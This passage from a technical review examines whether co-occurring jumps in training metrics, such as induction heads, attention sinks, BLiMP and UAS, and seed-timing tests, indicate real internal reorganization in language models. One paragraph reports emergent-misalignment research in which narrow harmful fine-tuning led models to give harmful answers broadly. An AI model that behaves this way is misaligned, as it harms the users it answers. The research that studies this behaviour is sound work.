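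The public MultiBERTs checkpoints have the same problem on a larger scale. Five of the 25 runs include intermediate checkpoints, but the first one after step 0 is at step 20,000. By then UAS has already spiked and levelled off, and most of the gain in BLiMP accuracy seems to have happened. These checkpoints are consistent with two onsets, but they would look much the same if both changes had occurred at the same time.

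Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) partly filled this gap in *Subspace Chronicles*. They restarted training from the same five initial models and saved 29 additional checkpoints in the first 20,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to read nine kinds of information from the activations, including parts of speech, dependency links and the topic of a text. Scores on most tasks rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so much of the learning was concentrated in one period. The scores for parts of speech and topic had nearly reached their final values by about step 10,000, but the score for dependency links kept climbing until about step 100,000. The study did not track UAS or BLiMP, so it does not show whether the two onsets came in the same order in these runs.

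Averaging over many items can also hide a sequence of separate rises, even with frequent checkpoints. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, saved small models every 100 steps. They split the sentence pairs in some BLiMP tests by whether the phrase that decides which sentence is correct had appeared word for word in the training text. On five tests, accuracy reached 80% for familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, and the delay varied from test to test. They had selected tests where a delay would be measurable and dropped one that showed none, so these five are not a typical sample. The results still show that a single BLiMP curve can combine several rises at different times, and the capabilities onset in BERT is the onset of an average over 67 such tests.

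### The same structure as a function of dataset size

In ordinary training, a model that has taken more steps has usually also seen more text, so a jump at a particular step could reflect either the amount of data or something about the training process at that moment. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied the amount of data separately. They trained a smaller, four-layer BERT for 10,000 steps on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five seeds per size. They measured UAS at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on text outside the training set.

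UAS stayed low with small datasets. As the datasets grew, it rose sharply over a narrow range of sizes, and the loss curves also changed abruptly. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because this version of UAS uses one head for all kinds of link instead of the best head for each kind.

Each point on this curve comes from separate training runs. A change in the learning rate at some step, or an unusual batch of text, would affect a curve over time, but it would not easily explain why models trained for the same number of steps on the same schedule acquire the structure only if their dataset is large enough. The result weakens the case for an outside cause and suggests that the structure appears when the data contain enough information to make it worth learning.

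Dataset size is still partly confounded with training time. Models trained on little data soon begin to memorize it, so their best checkpoint tends to come earlier, and their low UAS might only reflect less training. Catteau and colleagues therefore also tracked UAS throughout longer runs of 15,000 steps on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences. UAS rose abruptly only when the dataset was large enough, so stopping early does not explain the whole effect. They acknowledge that the exact dataset size at which the structure appears may depend on the learning rate.

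The study also analyzes a simplified attention model in which the link between time and data can be calculated. A head starts with a tiny alignment m₀ to the feature that it will eventually detect, and this alignment grows as m₀eᶜᵗ, where t is training time and c measures how strongly the loss favours the feature at the start. The alignment reaches a visible level ε at

t = (1/c) × ln(ε/m₀).

When the dataset is fixed, a penalty of strength λ holds the weights near zero, and the head begins to specialize only when the number of examples per input dimension exceeds λ/c. A larger c therefore reduces the time and data the head needs to begin specializing. These formulas hold when the initial weights are very small and the penalty is strong, so they suggest an explanation for BERT but don't prove it. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found a comparable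 data threshold for the first-layer part of an induction circuit.

Catteau and colleagues did not measure BLiMP accuracy, so we don't know whether grammatical ability, which appears later in training than the attention structure, also needs more data. They examined the four most common kinds of dependency link separately, and all four appeared at about the same dataset size, which they interpret as a sign that the model acquires them in a coordinated way. However, most of the datasets were 3,000 sequences apart in size, and thresholds closer together than that would look the same.

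## Whether timings stay together across runs and models

In all three BERT runs, the attention structure appeared before the grammatical ability. A stricter test would consider the time between the onsets as well as their order. If two metrics reflect one event inside a network, anything that delays the event should delay both onsets by about the same amount. Researchers can check this by retraining the network with a different seed, dataset or architecture and seeing whether the two onsets shift together.

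### How the test works

The table gives invented onsets, in training steps, for three metrics in five runs that differ only in seed.

| Seed | A | B | C | B minus A | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,300 | 5,100 | 300 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 5,400 | 4,900 | 200 | −300 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,900 | 5,600 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,100 | 6,200 | 5,200 | 100 | −900 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 100 | 100 |
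| Mean | 5,000 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 200 | 200 |

B and C both follow A by 200 steps on average, and their timing in seed 5 alone would not be enough to tell them apart. Across the five seeds, however, A's onset varies by 2,100 steps, while B's is never more than 300 steps behind it, and the correlation between the two is above 0.99. C's onset ranges from 900 steps before A's to 1,100 steps after it, with a correlation of −0.15. A and B may well reflect one event, but the close timing of A and C in seed 5 looks like chance.

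The test works only if the onsets vary across runs. Suppose A and another metric, D, both had their onsets at step 5,000 in every run. The gap between them would be constant, but a scheduled change in the learning rate at that step could cause this. The training text could also cause it, because in many experiments the seed changes only the initial weights and every run uses the same text in the same order. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to vary the schedule and the data order too.

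Onsets can also move together when the events are separate, because some runs may learn everything more slowly. If one run takes 25% longer than another at every stage, onsets at steps 4,000 and 12,000 move to 5,000 and 15,000. Across many runs that differ in speed this way, the two onsets would be strongly correlated even if the events were unrelated. Failing the test is therefore usually more informative than passing it, provided that the onsets are measured accurately, since measurement noise can hide a real connection.

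### Seeds that barely change the timing

Researchers often use Pythia, a family of open language models, to study training because its developers published 154 checkpoints from each run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten seeds per size. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the training batches. The training program shuffled the documents before cutting them into sequences, so no two seeds produced the same sequences.

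The timing was still very similar. In most runs, test accuracy and the scores of probes for linguistic information began to improve around step 1,000, and the probe scores levelled off around step 10,000. The group also fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, based on properties of the weights such as their overall size. The 31-million-weight models left the first state at step 7,000, give or take 700 steps. The 160-million-weight models all left it at the step-2,000 checkpoint, and only the largest models varied widely.

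A shared data order cannot explain this agreement, but a shared learning-rate schedule might, since every run used the same one. The agreement also makes the seeds less useful for the timing test. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the early changes of state may happen at times too consistent to show much about any link with the formation of circuits such as induction heads, and suggest that researchers may need to intervene in training instead.

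Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the seeds at each size to measure how much the models' next-token predictions differed between seeds. The predictions diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000. They then slowly began to converge again, at least in the larger models, at about the time the in-context learning score rose. Fehlauer and colleagues take this as a sign that induction heads may stabilize training. But their metric compares runs with each other, so it has no onset in any single run, and the seed-by-seed test does not apply. Their checkpoints in this period were at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so the timing of the two changes is known only to within a factor of two.

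Timings can also stay together when the architecture changes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text without standard attention heads, using more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. All three kinds of model went through similar phases, in which their predictions followed the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Since such different designs share these phases, the phases probably depend heavily on the statistics of the text. A transformer's attention heads might change during one of these phases without causing it.

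### Changing the batch size and context length

Changing the training settings can shift onsets much more than changing the seed. In their study of induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch size and context length (the number of tokens the model reads at once), using three seeds for each. The average onset of the prefix-matching score ranged from about 800 to about 20,000 steps across these settings. With the settings fixed, the typical variation between seeds was 2% to 16%.

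The same study comes close to a full timing test. Aoyama and colleagues dated the change in each of four metrics in 35 models by fitting three straight lines to the metric's curve and taking the point where the first two met. The prefix-matching score and logit attribution describe individual attention heads. Logit attribution measures how much a head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token. Recall accuracy and mean rank describe the whole model's predictions on repeated random sequences. Recall accuracy is the share of tokens it predicts correctly, and mean rank is the average position of the correct token in its ranking of all tokens.

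For each metric, they fitted the rule

onset in steps = constant × (batch size)^β × (context length)^γ.

If the four metrics reflected one event and the dating were perfect, β and γ would be the same for all of them.

| Metric | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| Recall accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 |
| Mean rank | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The onsets of the two head metrics shift almost exactly together. The onset of recall accuracy shifts more, and its 95% confidence interval for β does not overlap with that of the prefix-matching score. Under the fitted rules, with a context of 1,024 tokens, the onset of recall accuracy is 3.2 times that of prefix matching for a batch size of 16, but only 1.5 times for a batch size of 512. The two metrics might therefore seem to coincide in one experiment and be clearly separate in another.

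The scoring rule may explain part of this difference in timing, so the difference does not necessarily mean that there were two internal events. Recall accuracy counts a prediction only if the correct token ranks first, so it has the same threshold problem as exact match. In the run with a batch size of 512, mean rank improved abruptly, while accuracy gave the false impression that the model had failed to learn the task.

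Changing the batch size can also test a rival explanation. People tend to read a word more slowly when a language model gives it a low probability in its context. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models predict human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and then get worse. One explanation was that this turning point depends on the amount of training text itself. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it was instead linked to the formation of specialized attention heads, which happens at about the same time in Pythia.

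Among small models trained with various batch sizes, some formed the heads after only about 64 million tokens. In three of the four collections of reading times tested, the peak in fit moved with the time the heads formed instead of staying at two billion tokens. This is good evidence that the peak isn't tied to a fixed token count.

The evidence that the heads cause the decline is weaker. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time and tested whether removing a more specialized head improved the fit more. More than half of the correlations were not significant, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they penalized the specialized attention patterns during training, the fit usually declined less, but the results depended on the pattern and the reading data. Changing the batch size also alters the general pace of learning, so it can shift the timing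 of two early changes together even if neither causes the other.

### Induction heads and attention sinks in three models

Comparing models can separate changes that appear to coincide in one of them. During training, many of a language model's attention heads become attention sinks, which give much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Induction heads also develop during training, and researchers sometimes treat the two as parts of one change in attention. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested in three models whether sinks and induction heads form at the same time.

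The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each uses about a billion weights per token, though OLMoE has seven billion in total. Xu analyzed up to ten checkpoints per model (eight for OLMoE), spaced further apart as training went on. To classify a head, Xu divided its attention to a target position by its average attention to other positions. A head counted as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50 for the token that an induction head should attend to. It counted as a sink if, out of six possible targets, the first token had the highest ratio and that ratio was at least 30.

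| First checkpoint with | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 10% of heads as sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| At least 50% of heads as sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

In OLMo, it took 11 times as many tokens for half of the heads to become sinks as it took for induction heads to form. In OLMoE, it took 21 times as many. Xu concludes that sinks and induction heads form in two separate transitions.

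The factors are rough because each change happened somewhere between two checkpoints. OLMo had fewer than three induction heads at 10 billion tokens and had three by 23 billion. The share of its heads that were sinks reached half between 117 and 264 billion tokens, so the factor could be anywhere from about 5 to 26. OLMoE already had its induction heads at its first public checkpoint, so they formed by 20 billion tokens at the latest. Its share of sinks reached half between 104 and 419 billion tokens, which makes the factor at least 5. Even at the lowest possible factor, the two milestones are clearly separate in both models.

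The choice of milestone matters more. In OLMoE, the share of sinks was 3.5% at 20 billion tokens and passed 10% by 41 billion. Under the simple rule that puts the onset at a tenth of the total change, sinks began to spread between these two checkpoints. The large factor applies to when sinks became common, and the onsets may have been much closer together. In OLMo, the share was still 7.4% at 117 billion tokens, so the changes are far apart under either rule. In Pythia, the induction heads and the first 10% of sinks appear at the same checkpoint, but the checkpoint before it is at 1.1 billion tokens. Xu treats this coincidence as a limit of the checkpoints, not as evidence of one transition.

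The share of sinks also rose in different ways:

- In Pythia, it climbed from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at 300 billion.
- In OLMo, it stayed at 0% until at least 52 billion tokens, then went from 7% at 117 billion to 70% at 264 billion.
- In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 51% at 419 billion, and ended at 76%.

Xu calls the rise in OLMo a sharp phase transition and the other two gradual. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, and a steady climb between them would give the same two values. Xu acknowledges that the real change could be sharper or smoother. According to Xu, the difference in shape between OLMo and OLMoE must come from the architecture because both models learned from the same text collection. However, Xu had only one training run of each model, and another seed might have given a different curve.

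### A circuit that changes its members

The number of induction heads in these models settled early, but the set of heads kept changing. Xu compared the first induction heads in each model with those at the end of training. Of all the heads in either group, only 33% were in both for Pythia and OLMo, and 29% for OLMoE. In OLMo, the overlap was low because more heads became induction heads later. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also stopped behaving like induction heads. The attention ratios of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

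To test whether these heads still mattered, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured how well the models completed repeated pairs. In Pythia, the former induction heads had become sinks. Removing them when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect. In OLMoE, some of the former induction heads had instead come to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which helps other heads do induction. Removing one of these still lowered accuracy by about 3 points, a large drop from 4–5%.

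A rise in a metric that records only the strongest induction head shows when the function appears. But the metric can stay high while different heads later take over that function, so it may miss this turnover. The turnover may count as reorganization even if no behavioural metric jumps.

Even two metrics of the same head can start to change at very different points in training. Xu calculated each head's participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its outputs vary. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's attention ratio for induction was still only 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens, and reached 172 by 6.3 billion. In all ten final induction heads that Xu examined, the participation ratio was high by the time the head qualified as an induction head, and often earlier.

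Closer checkpoints can reveal much smaller gaps. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a similar problem with the public Pythia checkpoints, which were too far apart around the formation of induction heads. The study retrained a 14-million-weight Pythia model, saving it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, and compared its heads' induction scores with a measure of how strongly the losses on repeated tokens depend on each other. The induction scores began to rise just before the other measure did. The public checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart after the first thousand, could easily have missed this order.

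### Capabilities that appear at random times

The ten Pythia seeds look much less uniform when researchers follow single prompts instead of averages. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia with ten seeds each. They used one prompt for each of four tasks:

- copying the last item of a repeated string
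- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- choosing the right person's name at the end of a sentence that mentions two people

They said that a capability had emerged at the first checkpoint where the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

The time of emergence varied widely between seeds at the same model size, and larger models learned the tasks earlier on average. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The probability of the correct token also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the threshold used to define emergence was not the only cause of the suddenness.

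To test whether attention was responsible, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint after emergence with the one before it. They transferred each head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint to the same head in the earlier one, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Transferring the patterns of the top 16 heads together closed most of the performance gap. Some of these heads had changed from almost uniform attention to patterns that suit the task. For copying, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy.

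This is good causal evidence that the new attention patterns were enough to produce most of the ability, but much weaker evidence about timing. The group looked for important heads only between the two checkpoints on either side of the behavioural jump, so any internal change they found had to fall within that interval. A proper timing test would score the same kind of attention pattern at every checkpoint in every run, find its onset without looking at behaviour, and compare that with the onset of the behavioural jump in each seed. The wide spread between seeds would make this a demanding test, but the study does not report one.

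The group also discarded heads whose attention to the first token increased from every position, because many of the highest-ranked heads in early checkpoints behaved like sinks. This made the remaining attention patterns easier to interpret, but the discarded heads also changed in the same intervals, so the patterns the group displays are only part of the change in attention.

Within one model, different prompts for the same task could also succeed at different times. Baherwani and colleagues examined this in seven runs of a 410-million-weight model, all of which had learned to copy in every test prompt. The heads important for different prompts had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads. They suggest that the model may learn how to copy at one time and when to copy at another. If so, prompts that rely on the same internal change could still start succeeding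 at different times, so a failed timing test would not rule out a shared mechanism.

The group followed attention and behaviour more directly in a small artificial task, where each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. They trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads and tracked how widely each head spread its attention. In the jump they examined, the loss on one output bit fell abruptly between steps 2,500 and 3,000, and two heads narrowed their attention to the relevant inputs in the same period. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When the group added a bias towards the correct attention pattern, the model learned almost at once, which supports a causal link between the change in attention and the fall in loss.

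These results help explain why van der Wal and colleagues found such regular timing in Pythia models. An average can have a stable onset even if its parts do not. Suppose a model learns each of a benchmark's 100 questions at an independent random time, with a standard deviation of 5,000 steps. The average of these times then varies between seeds with a standard deviation of only 500 steps. Two unrelated benchmarks of this kind could rise at nearly the same time in every run. Metrics for single prompts or single heads vary more, which makes the timing test more informative.

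### Gradient peaks and behaviour in fine-tuning

Repeated runs take less compute with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful advice and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In some experiments, they trained only a very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model. The direction of these weights rotated sharply within a short part of training, around when the size of the loss gradient peaked. The researchers linked this rotation to a transition in behaviour, which they found in all the models they studied.

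The rotation and the gradient peak are not independent evidence of a change, because training uses the gradient to move the weights. Comparing the peak with behaviour is more informative. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured how the distribution of a model's answers changed during fine-tuning, and used a second language model to judge properties such as alignment and verbosity. They found that behaviour changed later than the gradient peak suggested. The peak may still mark the start of the change in behaviour, for example if the adapter first finds its direction and then has to grow before it affects many answers.

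## How independent metrics of one network can be

The gradient peak and the adapter's rotation are obviously linked, but most metrics overlap in less obvious ways. This overlap affects the likelihood ratio, because metrics that have to move together provide only one piece of evidence, however many a paper plots.

### Metrics as functions of the weights

A network's weights at time t form a long list of numbers, w(t). Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, wrote training metrics as functions of this list. The value of metric i is then

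mᵢ(t) = fᵢ(w(t)),

where fᵢ covers everything the researcher does to get the number, such as feeding in texts, reading off the outputs and averaging. If the weights change smoothly, the metric changes at the rate

dmᵢ/dt = ∇fᵢ(w) · dw/dt.

The gradient ∇fᵢ lists how much the metric changes per unit increase in each weight, and dw/dt is how fast each weight changes. Suppose a metric rises by 2 per unit increase in one weight and falls by 1 per unit increase in another. If these weights increase by 0.3 and 0.1 per step, the metric rises by 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 per step.

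How fast a metric changes depends on its gradient with respect to the weights and on the velocity of the weights, which is the same for every metric. A metric can therefore jump because the weights move faster, because the metric has become more sensitive to them, or because the weights have turned in a direction that affects it. If the weights speed up, many unrelated metrics can start changing faster at the same time.

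*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used the same equation to divide each change in the training loss among the individual weights. The equation is exact only for infinitely small steps. In one network, it overestimated the total fall in loss by 171% until the researchers included gradients from the middle and end of each step.

Two metrics computed from the same weights can be almost independent. If the weights moved in a random direction, the correlation between the changes in the two metrics would equal the cosine of the angle between the metrics' gradients. In a network with 3.6 million weights, two unrelated gradients typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,600,000, or 0.0005.

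Weights move in correlated ways during training. *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model* (2023) approximates the path of each weight as a scaled and shifted copy of one of a few shared paths, usually ten or fewer. If a network moved at random in only ten directions, two unrelated metrics would typically have a cosine of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so some agreement between metrics is normal.

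Lan and colleagues measured how much each layer of a three-layer network reduced the loss as the network learned to recognize handwritten digits. For each digit, they marked the 20 training steps at which each layer reduced the loss most. All three layers peaked at the same step 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the group shifted each layer's record at random by up to two steps. These peaks coincided during ordinary training, with no known reorganization. But the layers' contributions were all parts of one loss on the same images, so they shared more than the network's weights.

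One metric can also change sharply without the others. Hu and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition with 40 seeds and calculated 14 metrics from the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a statistical model that used all 14 metrics to assign each checkpoint to one of six states. The training loss fell to nearly zero while the networks were still in the first state. Results like this help the case for treating simultaneous jumps as evidence of reorganization, because the coincidence would not be informative if every metric jumped whenever one did.

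### Four kinds of overlap

Two metrics of a network can depend on each other in four ways:

- They share arithmetic if one follows partly or wholly from the other, or if both use the same intermediate number. For example, the metrics of Hu and colleagues include the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values) and the ratio of the L1 norm to another measure of their size. In one transition, both were among the three most influential metrics.
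- They share evaluation data if they use the same texts. If these texts happen to contain many lists, a model that learns to continue lists will improve on both metrics.
- They share a readout if both depend on the same procedure for turning the network's probabilities into something to score. In greedy decoding, for example, the model always writes its most probable next token. A small change in one probability can then alter the whole text, and with it every score of that text.
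- They share weights, as all metrics of one network do. Ideally, they have nothing else in common.

The argument from coincidence works only if the metrics agree because they depend on the same weights. Shared arithmetic, data or readouts can make metrics agree even if the network's structure stays the same. Agreement that comes from the weights doesn't prove that the network reorganized, but it at least depends on what happened inside the network.

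Researchers can test without a network whether metrics change together because of how they are calculated. They can construct a series of outputs in which one simple quantity improves steadily, then calculate all the metrics from those outputs. If the metrics' curves bend at the same point, the same pattern in a real network is weak evidence of a structural change.

### The overlap in the induction head study

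Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each and saved the loss on every token. Three of their four metrics come from these losses. The loss curve and the path of per-token losses use the same random token from each text, so a sharp fall in the average loss must also move the vector of per-token losses.

The in-context learning score uses the 50th and 500th tokens of the same texts as the loss curve. A random token is at one of these positions with probability 2/512, so only about 39 of the 10,000 tokens in the loss curve also count towards the score. But both metrics change when a model gets better at predicting tokens late in a text. Suppose the loss on the 50th token stays the same, and the improvement on later tokens grows with the logarithm of their position, reaching 0.25 nats at the 500th. The score then rises by 0.25 nats and the average loss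 falls by about 0.15, which would be easy to see on the loss curve.

The prefix-matching score uses neither losses nor natural text, so it has little in common with the in-context learning score except the network's weights. It is therefore a real check when the two scores rise together.

For the small models, the group also tracked a version of prefix matching that comes almost entirely from the weights. For each head, they combined its weight matrices with those of earlier heads into one matrix, running the model only to find which earlier heads attend to the previous token. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is large if the head tends to attend to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token. This sum correlated well with the prefix-matching score, so the score did not just reflect some peculiarity of random sequences. But both metrics measure the same property of a head,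 so their agreement is little evidence of a link between induction heads and in-context learning.

The experiments that removed single heads provide a more direct link. Olsson and colleagues recorded how the 10,000 losses changed across the transition and how they changed when a head was removed. For induction heads, the two changes went in opposite directions, so removing the head partly undid the transition. Both changes come from the same losses on the same texts, but this is true for every head, so it can't explain why induction heads differ from the rest.

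### What the overlap costs

Suppose one metric jumps in some window of training, and each of three other metrics has a 1 in 20 chance of jumping there if no structural change took place. If the three are independent, they all jump with probability (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. If the second and third always jump when the first does, the probability is 1 in 20. Most cases lie between these extremes. In the table, q is the probability that each of the last two metrics jumps, given that the ones before it did.

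| q | Probability that all three jump | Equivalent number of independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 8,000 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 500 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 80 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 31 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1.0 |

Dependence between the metrics can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that a structural change in the window has prior odds of 1 to 100 and would certainly make all three metrics jump. A joint jump then raises the probability of such a change to 99% if the metrics are independent, but only to 17% if they amount to a single check.

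In the induction head study, the loss curve and the path of losses add little evidence once the in-context learning score has jumped. For any one model, simultaneous changes in these three metrics therefore count as closer to one independent check than three. This overlap doesn't weaken the comparison with one-layer models or the experiments that removed heads, which are separate evidence.

### Word statistics in a small Shakespeare model

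Hong and Hong argue that the agreement of "multiple independent, continuous metrics" supports a genuine reorganization in their model, and that no single metric would be as convincing. The model has eight layers and reads up to 128 characters at a time. They trained it for 600 steps on Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 1.1 million characters, and had it write 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They report that the metrics changed together at around steps 230 to 250 in all five seeds, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

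Two of the statistics compare word counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. The dispersion is the variance-to-mean ratio of the number of correct or incorrect words in a 21-word window, and equals 1 for a Poisson distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution of counts with a Poisson distribution that has the same mean, and is zero only if the two match exactly.

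Recall that for independent words, of which a share p is correct, the dispersions are 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. But the two are linked even if the words are not independent. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21. If one count is three above its average, the other is three below, and both have the same variance V. The dispersions are therefore

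V/(21p) for correct words and V/(21(1 − p)) for incorrect words.

Their ratio is always (1 − p)/p, so they cross exactly when half of the words are correct. The "flip" between them shows only that the model went from mostly wrong words to mostly right ones.

This also helps to date the change. Hong and Hong report that at step 300 the dispersion is still near 1 for correct words and well below 1 for incorrect ones. Fewer than half of the words were therefore correct at that point, so the flip came at least 50 steps after the window in which all the metrics supposedly changed. Elsewhere, they describe step 300 as approaching the transition and step 350 as part of it. The vocabulary of correct words grows fastest between steps 250 and 400. They give no rule for dating onsets, and the changes seem to be spread over more than 20 steps.

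The divergence is also a function of p if the words are independent. Adell, Lekuona and Yu (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities*, derived an approximation for the divergence between the number of successes in n independent trials and a Poisson distribution with the same mean:

−½(p + ln(1 − p)) + p²/(12(1 − p)n).

With 21 words in a window, the second term is small. For incorrect words, 1 − p replaces p. This calculation follows from Hong and Hong's definitions, though they do not make it themselves.

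| Share of correct words, p | Dispersion, correct | Dispersion, incorrect | Divergence, correct | Divergence, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

As p rises, the divergence for correct words starts low and ends high, while the divergence for incorrect words starts high and ends low. Hong and Hong report this pattern, so p alone accounts for the overall course of four curves.

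The formula can also make steady improvement look sudden. The slope of the main term is p/(2(1 − p)), which is 0.125 at p = 0.2 and 2 at p = 0.8. The divergence for correct words therefore rises 16 times as fast at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.2, even if p climbs at a constant rate.

### Word length and vocabulary

The average length of correct words and the window counts have different formulas, but both depend on accuracy. Suppose the model tries to write words of one to five letters equally often and gets each letter right independently with probability c. A word is correct only if all its letters are right, so long words are rarely correct while c is low.

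| Letter accuracy, c | Share of correct words | Average length of correct words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.8 |

As accuracy improves from 0.3 to 0.8, the average length of correct words rises from 1.4 to 2.6 letters, although the model always attempts the same mix of words. Hong and Hong observed a rise from about 1.5 to 2.5. The example is crude, since a wrong letter can produce another real word, but it shows that correct words can get longer without the model finding a new way to build them.

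Hong and Hong also tracked the word "you". At first the model often wrote "y" on its own, then "yo" appeared for a while, and finally "you" rose sharply as the fragments declined. They interpret this as fragments joining into a stable word. The same sequence would occur if the model became better at choosing each next letter.

The variety of incorrect words is harder to explain by accuracy alone. It stayed level until about step 200, peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. A model that repeats a few fragments makes many errors but few different ones, so the peak depends on how varied the text is as well as on accuracy. The variety of incorrect words is therefore the most independent of the metrics, though it is still measured on the same 30,000 characters as the others.

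### What the calculation leaves unexplained

The rapid rise in p still needs an explanation, and it could reflect a reorganization. The calculation also doesn't predict a temporary reversal in the dispersion for correct words, which went back up towards 1 during the transition before settling at a lower value. If the words were independent and p rose steadily, the dispersion could only fall. Hong and Hong see the reversal and the peak in incorrect words as a sign that the model had to get worse before it could reach a better state. They compare this to physical systems that cross a barrier between two phases.

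A small amount of clustering is enough to produce such a reversal. If r is the average correlation between the correctness of two words in the same window, the dispersion for correct words is

(1 − p)(1 + 20r).

With p = 0.5, the dispersion returns to 1 if r is only 0.05. This would happen, for example, if half of the windows came from passages with 39% correct words and the other half from passages with 61%. Two competing phases could produce such a mixture, but so could a model that writes better after some openings than after others. Since the counts of correct and incorrect words have the same variance, clustering must raise both dispersions by the same factor. Researchers could therefore learn more by plotting p and r directly than by plotting both dispersions.

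Hong and Hong anticipate the objection that their metrics overlap. They point out that dispersion measures only the variance, while the divergence depends on the full shape of the distribution. During the reversal, dispersion was close to its Poisson value but the divergence stayed high, so the two were not "mathematically redundant". They are right, because two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different shapes. *Entropy and the Law of Small Numbers* also supports treating dependence between words separately, because it proves an upper bound on the divergence with one term for the probabilities of the individual events and another for the dependence between them.

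Two metrics can contain different information and still not be independent evidence. Height and weight are different measurements, for example, but a child's growth spurt raises both. The divergence adds information beyond the dispersion where the simple model fails, as it does during the reversal, but it adds almost no evidence for the main rise, where both metrics follow from p.

Hong and Hong also compare their metrics to the observables that physicists use to confirm a phase transition, such as heat capacity and magnetization. Physicists usually measure these with separate instruments, so an error in one measurement doesn't carry over to the others. But an unusual sample of text at a checkpoint would affect all of Hong and Hong's metrics there. Averaging over five seeds reduces the effect of unusual samples but doesn't remove effects of the decoding method that are the same in every run.

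### Whether greedy decoding brings back a threshold

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that all-or-nothing scores can create false jumps, so Hong and Hong chose continuous statistics. These statistics are continuous functions of the word counts, but each word is still scored as either correct or incorrect. The decoding method that produces the counts may also have a threshold.

They describe their decoding as greedy, with a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly the next character is chosen. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats greedy decoding as the limit as temperature goes to zero. The stated temperature would have no effect on purely greedy decoding, since it doesn't change which character is most probable.

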